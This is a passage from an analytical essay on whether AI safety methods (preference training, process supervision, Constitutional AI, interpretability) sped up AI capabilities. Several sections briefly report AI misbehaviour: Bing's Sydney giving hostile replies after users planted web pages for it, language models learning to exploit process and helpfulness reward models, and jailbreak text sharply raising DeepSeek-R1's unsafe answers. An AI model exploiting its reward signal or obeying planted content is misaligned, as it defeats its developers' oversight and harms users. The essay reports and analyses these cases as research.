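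Microsoft's Bing chatbot then seemed to prove Habryka right. The chatbot, which users came to know as Sydney, gave hostile and erratic replies. Habryka argued that Microsoft had trained it with the next best method, supervised training on chat transcripts, and that the resulting product was not commercially viable. If Microsoft did train it this way, Sydney would be a rare example of a large company trying to do without preference training.

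The evidence that Sydney had no preference training is weak, however. Habryka acknowledged that he was relying on guesses by the writer Gwern Branwen about how Microsoft had trained the system. By 2026 Ngo was stating it as fact, without offering new evidence. Even if the guess was right, Sydney may have failed because Microsoft did supervised training badly. Another participant observed that Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and an early-2022 version of Google's LaMDA chatbot did not, although neither had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Sydney also searched the web, and some users tried to plant pages for it to find, so it faced a kind of attack that ChatGPT did not. Habryka offered to bet that if Microsoft relied on more supervised training alone, the chatbot would still fail far more badly than ChatGPT.

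An experiment could settle how good a substitute imitation was for preference training. A developer would use each method to train a chatbot from the same pretrained model, spend the same amount on human work for each, and let both ordinary and hostile users try the two chatbots. The experiment could not show how the public would have received the weaker chatbot in November 2022. One participant in the exchange thought the popularity of Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, suggested that fine-tuning on dialogue and good prompting could be enough to impress people, but nobody in the exchange knew whether the company's models had also had preference training.

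### Whether somebody else would have done it

Even a method without a good substitute does little to speed up AI development if another group is about to develop it. Christiano was sure that someone would eventually have developed preference training. He gave the example of John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, so Christiano thought he would obviously have tried preference training or something equally good.

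Habryka found the example unimpressive because Schulman cared about safety. Ngo notes that Schulman co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early research agenda for the field. Habryka wanted to see a laboratory that had taken up preference training without influence from safety researchers. The only other laboratory he could name was Anthropic, and much of its staff had come from OpenAI. He also thought the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT was too long for a method that everyone was supposedly about to adopt. He put the gap at a year and a half, but it was closer to two and a half years.

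Habryka left out DeepMind, which had described its own preference-trained chatbot, Sparrow, two months before ChatGPT appeared, but the case supports his argument. Ngo writes that Geoffrey Irving led Sparrow's development, and Irving had worked on preference training at OpenAI before moving to DeepMind. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, later recalled that he had expected the method to fail because using reinforcement learning alone seemed too easy. He concluded afterwards that "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Hassabis was speaking with hindsight, but DeepMind was known for reinforcement learning, and if its head did not expect the method to work, other companies may not have been close to it either.

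*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a reply to Christiano from the AI safety company Conjecture, gives a general reason for doubt. It argues that markets reliably find valuable ideas only when many well-informed people compete to find them. Few researchers were working at the frontier of machine learning, and before ChatGPT they were under little commercial pressure. Conjecture's example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. A small circle around AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on language models, knew about the technique for a few years before it spread. Once it was public, developers began training models to reason this way, and the models improved significantly.

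The example shows that a useful method can go unnoticed for years, but not that preference training would have. Christiano and his colleagues published the method in 2017, and OpenAI had published versions for language models by 2020. If other companies were slow to adopt it, they may have missed its value, as Conjecture would expect, or they may have judged that the models of the time were not yet good enough to justify the effort. Internal plans from Google, Meta and other companies in 2021 and 2022 would help decide between these explanations.

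The argument that others would have done it has a further problem. According to Ngo, people concerned about AI safety were deeply involved in all three ChatGPT-like systems developed in 2022, at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Each group could tell itself that holding back would achieve nothing because someone else would go ahead, but that someone else was most likely another group of safety researchers reasoning the same way. Ngo considers this a colossal coordination failure.

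Christiano and Ngo may both be right, because they compare the past with different alternatives. If Christiano alone had worked on something else, a colleague might soon have taken his place, and his own effect would be small. The delay could have been much longer if everyone in the movement had done so. Ellul's point about near-simultaneous inventions is also harder to apply here, because although three laboratories produced similar chatbots within months of each other, people who had worked together at OpenAI carried the method to the other two.

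Anthropic's conduct suggests that restraint was possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in an interview that the company had a usable version of its chatbot Claude before ChatGPT came out, but held it back for fear of accelerating a race. A commenter on Ngo's history who mentioned this wanted confirmation from someone with less of a stake in the story. If the account is accurate, Anthropic's restraint delayed a popular chatbot only until OpenAI released one.

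Habryka also accused defenders of preference training of changing their argument. Before ChatGPT, he recalled, people had justified the work partly by saying that it would probably not happen without them. Christiano replied that he had always expected it to happen and thought it valuable to have it earlier. His position is consistent if he also counts the harms of having it earlier. If safety researchers brought the method forward by a year, they had an extra year to study it, but companies also had an extra year to sell it. A commenter on Ngo's history calls it accounting fraud when people claim that the good effects of their work would not otherwise have happened but treat the bad effects as inevitable.

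### Turning $10 billion into weeks

Christiano at first thought Habryka's $10 billion estimate was wildly excessive, partly because he took it to refer to OpenAI's valuation. Habryka meant extra investment across the AI industry. He guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, including about $100 billion for new companies and the rest inside firms such as Google and Microsoft. He thought the total could easily vary by half from one year to another, and that about half of this variation, or $50–125 billion, depended on whether particular products took off. To have added $10 billion, ChatGPT needed to account for only 8–20% of that amount, which seemed reasonable to him for the most successful AI product so far.

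Christiano had objected that if ChatGPT gets credit for $10 billion of investment, then GPT-3, better chips, the existence of OpenAI and many other things deserve similar amounts, and the total soon exceeds everything anyone invested. He later withdrew part of the objection. Independent influences partly cancel out, so their variances (their squared typical sizes) add up, not the sizes themselves. A hundred independent influences worth $10 billion each, up or down, produce a typical variation of only $100 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². ChatGPT could therefore have had a $10 billion effect while explaining only 1% of the variance in AI investment.

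Christiano accepted the figure once he understood it. Ten billion dollars is 5% of $200 billion and 2% of $500 billion. He guessed that raising investment by 2–5% would bring forward AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only one year. A simple calculation gives similar results. If progress were proportional to spending, an extra 2–5% in one year would add 7 to 18 days of progress at that year's rate, though diminishing returns would reduce this. Christiano estimated that the release of ChatGPT as a whole caused a speed-up of one to four weeks.

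Habryka estimated a larger effect from the same investment. He thought the money ChatGPT attracted would go towards AGI more directly than most AI spending, so he weighted it three to five times as heavily, which raises Christiano's one or two weeks to between 3 and 10. He also allowed for some chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race, and for investment leading to further investment, which raised his estimate to 8–16 weeks. He was as worried about the number of companies joining the race as about how soon AGI would arrive, since he expected regulation to be much harder once both Microsoft and Google were committed.

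They ended up with estimates of up to a month and of two to four months, after what had looked like a fundamental disagreement. The numbers behind these estimates are guesses, and the total for 2023 is especially doubtful. Another participant calculated that $50 billion of spending by one big technology company would imply about 55,000 people working on AI, when such a company employed 100,000 to 200,000 people in total. He thought $50 billion for all the big companies together was more realistic. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for new companies would make the total $150 billion, and $10 billion would be almost 7% of that. Better accounts of AI spending could correct this part of the calculation. How much weight to give each dollar would remain a judgement, because nobody can observe how 2023 would have gone without ChatGPT.

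Conjecture argues that even small gains matter because progress is exponential early on, so a slight push now could bring dangerous AI significantly closer. But if capability doubles every year and a new method raises it by 5%, the improved curve is about 26 days ahead of the old one. Ten years later, the absolute difference between the curves is about a thousand times larger, but the improved one is still only 26 days ahead. An early push brings dangerous AI forward by more than the original head start only if it also raises the rate of growth, for instance by permanently drawing more people and money into the field, which is the effect Habryka was worried about. Conjecture adds that if every safety researcher excuses a small acceleration, the accelerations add up.

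### Scaling in the name of alignment

Christiano told Habryka that critics were focusing on the wrong work. He thought that if safety researchers had done harm, more of it came from helping to train language models than from preference training. Ngo's history is largely about the charge that helping to train language models did harm.

Amodei led OpenAI's safety team before he founded Anthropic, and he pushed OpenAI to scale up from its first GPT model to GPT-2 and then GPT-3. Ngo writes that Amodei defended this in significant part as a help to alignment research. According to the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, Amodei told her in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough for people to give it feedback and have a meaningful conversation with it about human values. Irving recalled the same reasoning to the writer Sebastian Mallaby. The team had struggled to get language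 models to follow instructions, so it decided to make the models stronger. Amodei then led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips. Christiano has told Ngo that he did not support scaling GPT-2.

WebGPT, OpenAI's model that searched the web before answering, is another of Ngo's examples. He remembers Schulman arguing that it was alignment work because a model that could look things up would be more honest, which persuaded several researchers who cared about alignment to join. ChatGPT later inherited much of WebGPT's code, and a member of the team described the product to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". In a reply to Ngo, a researcher who was at OpenAI said he had argued at the time that WebGPT would obviously not help with alignment in this way.

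At DeepMind, the few people thinking seriously about AGI expected it to come from agents that learned in simulated worlds, and they paid little attention to OpenAI's first language models. Ngo credits Irving's arrival with changing this. In 2020 Irving and a colleague, Jack Rae, started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Some people at DeepMind argued that language models were a safer route to AGI than reinforcement learning, so speeding up their development would reduce the danger. Ngo doubts they were sincere. He says anyone frightened of reinforcement learning should have hesitated to apply it to language models, yet alignment researchers at all three companies enlarged their language models and then applied reinforcement learning to them.

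That inference goes further than the evidence. A person could reasonably think that a language model with a little reinforcement learning is safer than an agent trained only with reinforcement learning. Sam Marks leads a safety team at Anthropic and thinks some link between alignment and commercial progress is unavoidable. He replied to Ngo that language models have probably turned out to be the safer path, partly because they reason in text that people can read.

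The third company, Anthropic, described its first paper as an attempt to tackle alignment directly. Ngo objects that no general-purpose assistant of this kind existed yet, so the researchers invented one to have something to align, and it became the predecessor of Claude.

Ngo had also written that Amodei was unwilling to hold back even OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which showed how predictably language models improve with size, data and computing power. He retracted this after one reply pointed to evidence that OpenAI had held the paper back for about six months, and another gave a second-hand report that Amodei had opposed publishing it. Ngo had inferred Amodei's attitude from the fact that Amodei led the team and was the paper's senior author. The retraction doesn't affect most of the history, but it is a reason to be cautious about the parts that concern motives. Much of Ngo's case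 is that people were rationalising, and while documents can show who trained which model and what reasons they gave, they rarely show whether people believed those reasons.

Ngo says he isn't confident that accelerating AI was bad for the world, because judging this would take large-scale reasoning about consequences that he doesn't trust himself to do. He also doesn't estimate the size of the acceleration. One commenter guessed that the safety community as a whole had brought AI progress forward by 24 to 48 months at most. That is many times larger than anyone's estimate for ChatGPT, which would make sense if the community's main contribution was scaling language models.

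### The overhang argument

Christiano's other defence, which would apply even if the speed-up was large, concerned overhang, meaning unused potential that could later allow a sudden jump in capability. Suppose that a system's ability depends on the available hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, and that hardware grows tenfold in five years whatever anyone does. If developers adopt better methods as they find them, ability rises gradually. If they hold back methods that would raise efficiency tenfold, and someone releases them all in the fifth year, ability rises tenfold almost at once and nobody has time to adapt.

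Christiano thought that avoiding preference training would have created such an overhang. People would have underestimated language models for longer, and progress would have been faster and more abrupt once they discovered their mistake. Similarly, he would rather see the first training runs for world-changing AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because a field that is still spending little has more room for a sudden increase. Both arguments rest on his belief that most useful safety work will happen when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous. He therefore valued a month of delay at that stage more than a month now, and he expected these effects to cancel most of the benefit of slowing down.

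Conjecture replies that using up an overhang is the same activity as discovering new capabilities. It argues that nobody has a theory for predicting which capabilities are safe in which model, so each discovery carries a risk, and the risk grows as models improve. A method that is harmless in GPT-3 may be harmful in its successors, and developers will build it into them sooner if they already know about it.

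Ngo criticizes how people used the argument. Doing something earlier normally lets people do more afterwards, so anyone who claims the opposite has to name a bottleneck that will limit progress later. Safety researchers found reasons to speed up algorithms, investment and public understanding of AI, each time assuming that something else would be the bottleneck. Ngo calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps". Hardware was the last plausible one, and the spending boom has been easing it. He recalls Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster algorithmic progress would relieve an overhang in computing power. Ngo later learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the supply of hardware, and the argument depended on that supply being limited.

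His last objection concerns AI systems that improve AI software. Several people who work on AI risk, Christiano among them, now take seriously the possibility that such systems could produce very rapid progress without any more hardware. If that is right, Ngo argues, work that people justified as reducing a hardware overhang was pulling everyone towards the dangerous period all along. (He doesn't expect this kind of take-off himself.)

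A commenter who defended the overhang argument thought Ngo had misdescribed it. Everyone agreed that working on capabilities now would bring the dangerous period closer. The argument was that progress through that period would be slower because less hardware would exist then. This also applies to software-driven progress, since AI systems doing research need hardware to run on. Another commenter replied that the dangerous period now seems likely to coincide with the steepest growth in hardware spending, which would be about the worst possible timing. The defender conceded that the argument is seriously weakened if impressive demonstrations attract more investment in hardware, though a different commenter believed that chip factories were already at capacity and that money alone could not increase their output.

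Records of investment and chip production could show whether ChatGPT increased the supply of hardware or only changed who bought it. If it increased the supply, the release added to the stock of hardware it was supposed to use up. Researchers can also observe how much AI systems speed up software progress when hardware stays fixed. Neither kind of evidence would show how abruptly AI would have advanced if nobody had released a popular chatbot in 2022. People who think safety research can make real progress without dangerous systems to study will also value the weeks or months lost at the beginning more than Christiano does.

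## Safety methods reused to train and design stronger models

Critics cite preference training more than any other safety method, but researchers have also used other safety methods to train and design models. Some have trained models to reason better with a technique for checking reasoning one step at a time. Others have replaced human judges with AI ones, or have designed a neural network around a finding from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model. The safety work's contribution is easier to establish in some of these cases than in others. The weakest evidence is that two projects share people or ideas. It is stronger evidence if later researchers cite the safety work as a reason for what they built. The best evidence is an experiment in which a system performs better with the safety method than without it.

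### Checking a solution step by step

Language models solve hard problems more often when they write out their reasoning before they answer, but one mistake can make a long solution wrong. Developers can train a reward model to catch such mistakes, using one of two kinds of feedback. An outcome reward model predicts whether the final answer is correct, while a process reward model predicts whether each step is correct, given the problem and the steps before it.

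Suppose a model has to solve x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. It writes 5x = 2(3x − 7), then 5x = 6x − 7, and concludes that x = 7. It failed to double the 7, and the right answer is 14. With outcome supervision, the reward model learns only that the solution failed, while process supervision teaches it that the second line is wrong. Outcome supervision can also mislead the reward model, because a solution with two mistakes that cancel out counts as correct.

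*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) gives safety reasons for preferring process supervision, which rewards a model for reasoning that people endorse. Such reasoning is more likely to be readable, whereas a model rewarded only for outcomes might learn to exploit the reward and, in the worst case, become misaligned. As with preference training, the work was also meant to make models more useful. The OpenAI researchers wanted models to be better at mathematics, and they describe catching errors as essential to improving models' reasoning.

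In an earlier comparison, from 2022, Uesato and colleagues, including Geoffrey Irving, found that process and outcome supervision led to about the same error rate on school arithmetic problems, though process supervision needed less data. Lightman and colleagues used a stronger model, harder problems and much more feedback. They had a version of GPT-4 without preference training write solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. Labellers then marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first negative one. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers mostly saw solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the model had the most to learn from those.

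A process reward model estimates the probability that each step of a solution is correct, and the researchers multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution. Five steps that each have a 95% chance of being correct score 0.77. If four steps have a 98% chance and the fifth only 30%, the solution scores 0.28, so one doubtful step is enough to give a solution a low score.

Lightman and colleagues tested the reward models on 500 problems they had kept out of training. They generated 1,860 solutions to each problem and submitted the one a reward model rated highest. The process reward model's choices were correct 78.2% of the time. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than choosing the most common answer, and the process reward model's lead over both grew with the number of solutions. The pattern was similar on 234 questions from recent mathematics, physics and chemistry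 exams. Choosing from 100 solutions per question, the process reward model got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for the most common answer.

The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the large experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback. The researchers therefore ran a smaller experiment that varied only the kind of supervision, with the large process reward model providing the labels instead of humans. Process supervision performed better at every amount of data they tried.

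This gain is demonstrated but limited. Lightman and colleagues deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so the model that wrote the solutions did not improve. They improved the choice among its solutions, and the process reward model often picked out correct answers to problems that GPT-4 solved only a few per cent of the time. A developer who wanted those answers would have had to pay for hundreds of attempts at each question.

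Lightman and colleagues conclude that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, and they hope this will lead more developers to adopt it. The claim holds for accuracy in mathematics, which they measured, but they say they don't know how far it extends to other fields. It holds less well for financial cost, because a program can check the final answers to MATH problems for almost nothing, while process supervision took 800,000 human judgements. The experiments show that the method selects correct solutions more reliably, but they didn't measure any safety benefit, such as whether a model trained with it would be less likely to deceive people.

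### A reasoning model trained without process rewards

OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length, in September 2024. The announcement described reinforcement learning on the model's chain of thought but not how OpenAI computed the reward, so outsiders cannot tell whether a process reward model was involved. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had earlier called reinforcement learning on the solution-writing model "a natural next step", so o1 continued their line of research. To show that a process reward model contributed to o1, OpenAI would have to publish the reward it used or a comparison of o1 with a version trained on final answers alone.

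DeepSeek, whose model appeared four months later, was more forthcoming. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, that learned to reason only from rewards a program could check. One reward was for correct answers in mathematics, coding and logic, and another, with equal weight, was for keeping the reasoning separate from the answer. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and DeepSeek scored each answer relative to the rest:

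advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes everything in a correct answer more likely, including any mistaken steps the model later abandoned. If all 16 answers are wrong, the model learns nothing from that attempt. Process supervision was supposed to fix both weaknesses.

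R1-Zero did well without process rewards. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. On the 500 problems that Lightman and colleagues had set aside, now the standard benchmark MATH-500, R1-Zero averaged 95.9% and the finished R1 97.3%, without choosing among many attempts. DeepSeek started from a different and newer base model, so comparing these figures with 78.2% is weak evidence about which kind of supervision is better. The results do show that a developer could build a strong reasoning model without process rewards by early 2025.

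DeepSeek had tried process reward models. It found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning, and hard to judge whether an intermediate step was correct, since models judged poorly and people were too expensive. The language model also learned to exploit the process reward model, and retraining the reward model took more computing power and complicated the procedure. DeepSeek adds that its failure doesn't prove the approach cannot work, and reports that process reward models are good at picking the best of several answers, which is the use that Lightman and colleagues had tested. The two sets of results are compatible because a checker can be good at ranking solutions from a model that wasn't trained against it, and still fail once training rewards the model for exploiting the checker's mistakes.

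DeepSeek's test on Qwen2-Math-7B is partial evidence that DeepSeek did more than copy what OpenAI had discovered. The model came out shortly before o1, so its training text could not have included o1's reasoning. After reinforcement learning with checkable answers, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, while the ordinary instruction-following version scored 7.9%. Copied reasoning therefore cannot explain the improvement, but o1's success may still have encouraged DeepSeek to spend heavily on the approach.

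The reinforcement learning itself draws partly on preference training. DeepSeek's algorithm is a simpler version of proximal policy optimisation, which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, and it keeps a penalty for drifting from a reference model. John Schulman and others had developed proximal policy optimisation for reinforcement learning in general, with no special connection to safety. Preference-training researchers then showed that it worked on language models at a reasonable cost. If safety work helped produce reasoning models, the contribution of preference training is better documented than that of process supervision.

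Rewarding only outcomes can also leave a model's reasoning hard to read, as it did with R1-Zero, which sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the finished R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the right language. In a trial on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but slightly lowered coding scores. Making the reasoning readable therefore had a small positive alignment tax. Lightman and colleagues found a negative tax for a different method, so the effect on performance depends on how the reasoning is made readable.

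### Process rewards after the human labels

Other researchers have continued to develop process rewards, mostly to improve reasoning. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) uses automation to avoid expensive labels. One way to automate the labels is to have a model finish a solution from a given step and check whether it reaches the right answer. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) adds a bonus of this kind to a separate reward for the correctness of the step. Researchers have also applied process rewards to AI agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions. A single action is rarely clearly right or wrong, so researchers estimate its value from how the task turns out, according to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026).

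These versions give up much of the original safety argument. Lightman and colleagues valued process supervision because it rewarded reasoning that people had endorsed. If a step earns a reward because it tends to lead to the right answer, the model is learning from outcomes again, with the reward spread over more steps. A step that no person would approve of can earn as much as a sound one. Later researchers mainly kept the more precise feedback, which Lightman and colleagues had credited for the better performance. Other work stays closer to the original aim by training checkers with formal verification tools, which accept a step only if it follows from what came before.

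*Let's Verify Step by Step* clearly influenced this research. *ScalePRM* (2025), which trains process reward models without known answers, uses that paper's title as the instruction to its checkers. The performance gains are less certain. *VeriGate* (2026) reports that process reward models help a model learn which steps mattered, but that models trained directly on their scores exploit their errors, as DeepSeek had found. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) summarises earlier findings that existing process reward models usually failed on problems harder than those in two standard collections, and did worse than language models prompted to criticise each step.

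### From a constitution to AI judges

The cost of human labels limited both process supervision and preference training. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* addressed that cost by having a model do some of the judging, guided by a constitution of roughly ten written principles.

In the first stage, the researchers gave a model trained only to be helpful a set of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. When asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommended an app. They then told the model to criticise its answer using one of the principles and to rewrite it. The new answer called the plan an invasion of privacy and advised against it. After several rounds, each with a principle chosen at random, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on the final answers.

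The second stage resembles ordinary preference training. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a language model chose the one that better fitted a principle. The researchers combined these AI judgements of harm with human judgements of helpfulness, trained a reward model on both and used it for reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than equally helpful assistants trained on human judgements of harm. It was also less evasive, because it explained its objections to requests.

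The Anthropic researchers' main safety purpose was to prepare for systems that people cannot supervise unaided, and they wanted to find out how little human input supervision needs. They say the method will work for more powerful systems only if the supervising model keeps up in ability and stays aligned, and they warn that automating these decisions could make them harder to see. They also wanted to save time. With human feedback, changing the objective requires collecting new labels, whereas with a constitution a developer can rewrite a sentence. Saving this time is as useful to a company improving its product as to a safety team.

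Stronger models also make better AI judges. The researchers wrote 438 pairs of answers to test whether a model could pick the more helpful, honest or harmless one. Larger models did better, especially if they reasoned before choosing. The trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would match reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. A developer that trains a stronger model therefore gets a better judge for training the next one.

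DeepSeek used an AI judge to compare answers for helpfulness, a task Anthropic had left to people. To train R1's reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek had its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare pairs of answers to everyday requests. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order because judges tend to favour answers in a particular position. DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear winner and matched the lengths of winning and losing answers so that the reward model would not simply learn to prefer long ones. This produced 66,000 pairs. DeepSeek trained a separate reward model for safety on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe.

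DeepSeek says the procedure builds on the one it used for DeepSeek-V3. The procedure resembles the second stage of *Constitutional AI*, but DeepSeek may not have got the idea there, since anyone with a capable model who needed many judgements might have thought of it.

It is also hard to say how much the AI judgements helped. R1 scored 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of open-ended answers, and 92.3 on a similar test called Arena-Hard. R1-Zero, which had no training on general requests, scored 24.7 and 53.6. But R1 had also learned from demonstrations of writing and other general tasks, so these differences don't isolate the effect of the AI judgements. Some of the improvement may also come from learning to write answers that AI judges score highly, because an AI judge grades both tests and DeepSeek-V3 had used Arena-Hard's prompt format when it compared answers for training. Better evidence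 comes from human votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots. A week after its release, R1 shared first place there with o1 and a Google model in a ranking that corrects for length and formatting.

Reusing the method did not make R1 safer than DeepSeek-V3. Without an external filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of DeepSeek's safety questions, compared with 17.6% for DeepSeek-V3. When DeepSeek added text designed to get around the models' safeguards, R1's rate rose to 85.9% and DeepSeek-V3's to 36.4%. The models differ in many ways, so the AI judgements may not have caused the difference, but a developer can adopt a technique from safety research without making its model safer.

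### Rubrics for work without a right answer

DeepSeek found that a language model can also reliably grade answers of a phrase or a single sentence by comparing them with the correct answer. This worked much less well for long or open-ended writing, where people may disagree about what is correct. Much of what customers want from AI is writing of this kind, such as legal memos, medical advice and research plans.

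A rubric is one way to extend reinforcement learning to such work. Experts or a language model write a list of criteria for each task, and an AI judge decides which of them an answer meets. If the task is to advise a parent whose child has a fever, a rubric might give five points for a correct dose of medicine, four for naming the symptoms that need a doctor and one for plain language. An answer that gives the right dose in plain language but leaves out the symptoms earns 6 out of 10. An answer that covers the dose and the symptoms in medical jargon earns 9, so reinforcement learning favours it. The judge makes several narrow decisions instead of one broad one, and a person can read the list and correct it.

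Rubrics resemble Anthropic's constitution in that an AI judge applies written standards and the result becomes a reward. A constitution's principles apply across many conversations, and the judge uses them to choose between two answers, whereas a rubric belongs to one task and lets the judge score a single answer. Teachers and examiners have used marking schemes for much longer than either, so the resemblance alone is weak evidence that developers needed safety research to think of rubrics.

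Ngo predicts in *What just happened?* that overseeing tasks with no checkable answer "might be the next big capabilities bottleneck". Safety researchers call this problem scalable oversight, and they look for ways to judge outputs that are too hard or too numerous for people to check unaided. Ngo expects most of their methods to produce valuable training data for current models but not to oversee much stronger ones reliably. If he is right, developers will get most of the benefit while the original safety problem stays unsolved.

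DeepSeek's experience suggests that flaws in reward models limit how long developers can train on preferences. The last stage of R1's reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the final 400, because longer training on them risked teaching the model to exploit the reward model. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming. A reward model that was harder to exploit, which safety researchers are also trying to build, could have let DeepSeek train for longer on general requests.

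The other half of Ngo's prediction is harder to test. Researchers could develop an oversight method on weak models and measure how often it misses errors by stronger ones that experts can still check, but they could not run this test on models whose errors no expert can find, which are the models Ngo is worried about. Supporters of the work can also reply that developers who lack good judges may keep training by relying on checkable answers wherever they can, and Lightman and colleagues regard rewards based only on outcomes as the less safe option. This is a good argument for building judges if development would continue anyway, but a weaker one if a lack of good judges is currently holding back AI in fields such as law and management.

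### Induction heads and the H3 architecture

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained model produces its answers. Many do this for safety, because by studying a model's internal workings they might notice a dangerous tendency that its behaviour doesn't reveal. One of their best-known discoveries, the induction head, later helped other researchers design a competitor to the transformer.

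A transformer processes text with attention heads, small components that look back at earlier tokens and copy information forward. An induction head continues a pattern that has already appeared, and it needs two attention heads in different layers. Suppose a text mentions "Mrs Dalloway" and, a page later, the model reaches "Mrs" again. The head in the earlier layer has attached to each token a record of the token before it, so "Dalloway" carries the record "Mrs". The head in the later layer matches the current token to that record and makes "Dalloway" more likely as the next token. The survey *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) describes this copying as fundamental to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt without further training.

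Anthropic's *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that induction heads may account for most in-context learning in transformers. The evidence is strong for small attention-only models, because researchers could take them apart and switch off individual heads, but it is mostly correlational for large models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tests induction heads on an artificial prediction task. Switching off these heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance, while a model with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

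Attention is expensive for long texts because it compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. State space models avoid this by carrying a running summary of the text from token to token. If u is the current input, x the summary and y the output, then at position i

x(i) = A·x(i−1) + B·u(i)

y(i) = C·x(i) + D·u(i)

where A, B, C and D are matrices. The work grows only slightly faster than the length of the text. In 2022, however, state space models were clearly worse than transformers at modelling language.

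To find out why, *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used two small tests. In the induction test, a model has to remember which token followed a special marker. In the recall test, it reads pairs such as "a 2, c 4, b 3, d 1", is then given "a", and has to answer "2". Fu and colleagues chose these tests because the Anthropic paper had argued that the abilities behind them explain most in-context learning. Two existing state space models, S4D and Gated State Spaces, did badly on the induction test and imperfectly on the recall test. Fu and colleagues concluded that such models had trouble remembering particular tokens and comparing tokens.

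They designed a layer called H3 to supply both abilities. One part stores the most recent tokens, using a matrix that shifts its contents by one place at each step, so [a, b, c] becomes [0, a, b]. When the model reads 2, this part still holds the a that came before it. H3 multiplies the signals for a and 2 to link them, and another part stores the link for the rest of the text. When a appears again, a further multiplication retrieves the 2. An induction head works similarly, since it also depends on a record of the preceding token and a later match.

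The table gives the researchers' results. The test scores are percentages for small two-layer models. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. The perplexity figures are for models with about 125 million parameters that all received the same amount of training on web text.

| Model | Induction test | Recall test | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
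| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | not given | not given | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | not given | not given | 19.6 |

H3 closed most of the gap between state space models and transformers, and its design follows from the tests, so this is good evidence that an interpretability finding contributed to a capability gain. However, the tests are an imperfect guide to language ability, because Gated State Spaces did worse than S4D on both tests but had lower perplexity.

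The better-known result is that H3 with two attention layers beat the transformer by a full point. Gated State Spaces with two attention layers already beat the transformer by 0.8 points, so replacing it with H3 added only 0.2. H3 may have added so little because attention layers can do the remembering and comparing themselves.

Fu and colleagues then trained larger hybrids. The largest, with 2.7 billion parameters, averaged 56.8% on the SuperGLUE language tests, compared with 55.5% and 54.6% for two transformers of the same size from other developers. A hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer. That speed comes from the running summary, which any state space model has, not from interpretability. Interpretability also had nothing to do with FlashConv, the paper's new, faster method for computing state space models on graphics chips.

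H3 influenced later designs, but the effects of its two contributions are hard to separate. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of state space models, credits H3 with first closing most of the gap to attention in language modelling. It also calls FlashConv a direct ancestor of later methods for running such models efficiently. Dao later co-developed Mamba, the best-known state space model, so part of this line of work goes back to a safety-motivated study of transformers and part to hardware engineering. The Anthropic paper gave Fu and colleagues a reason to think the recall test mattered, but they took the test itself from a 2016 paper on neural-network memory. Researchers trying to improve state space models might have settled on it without the Anthropic paper.

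### Using interpretability during training

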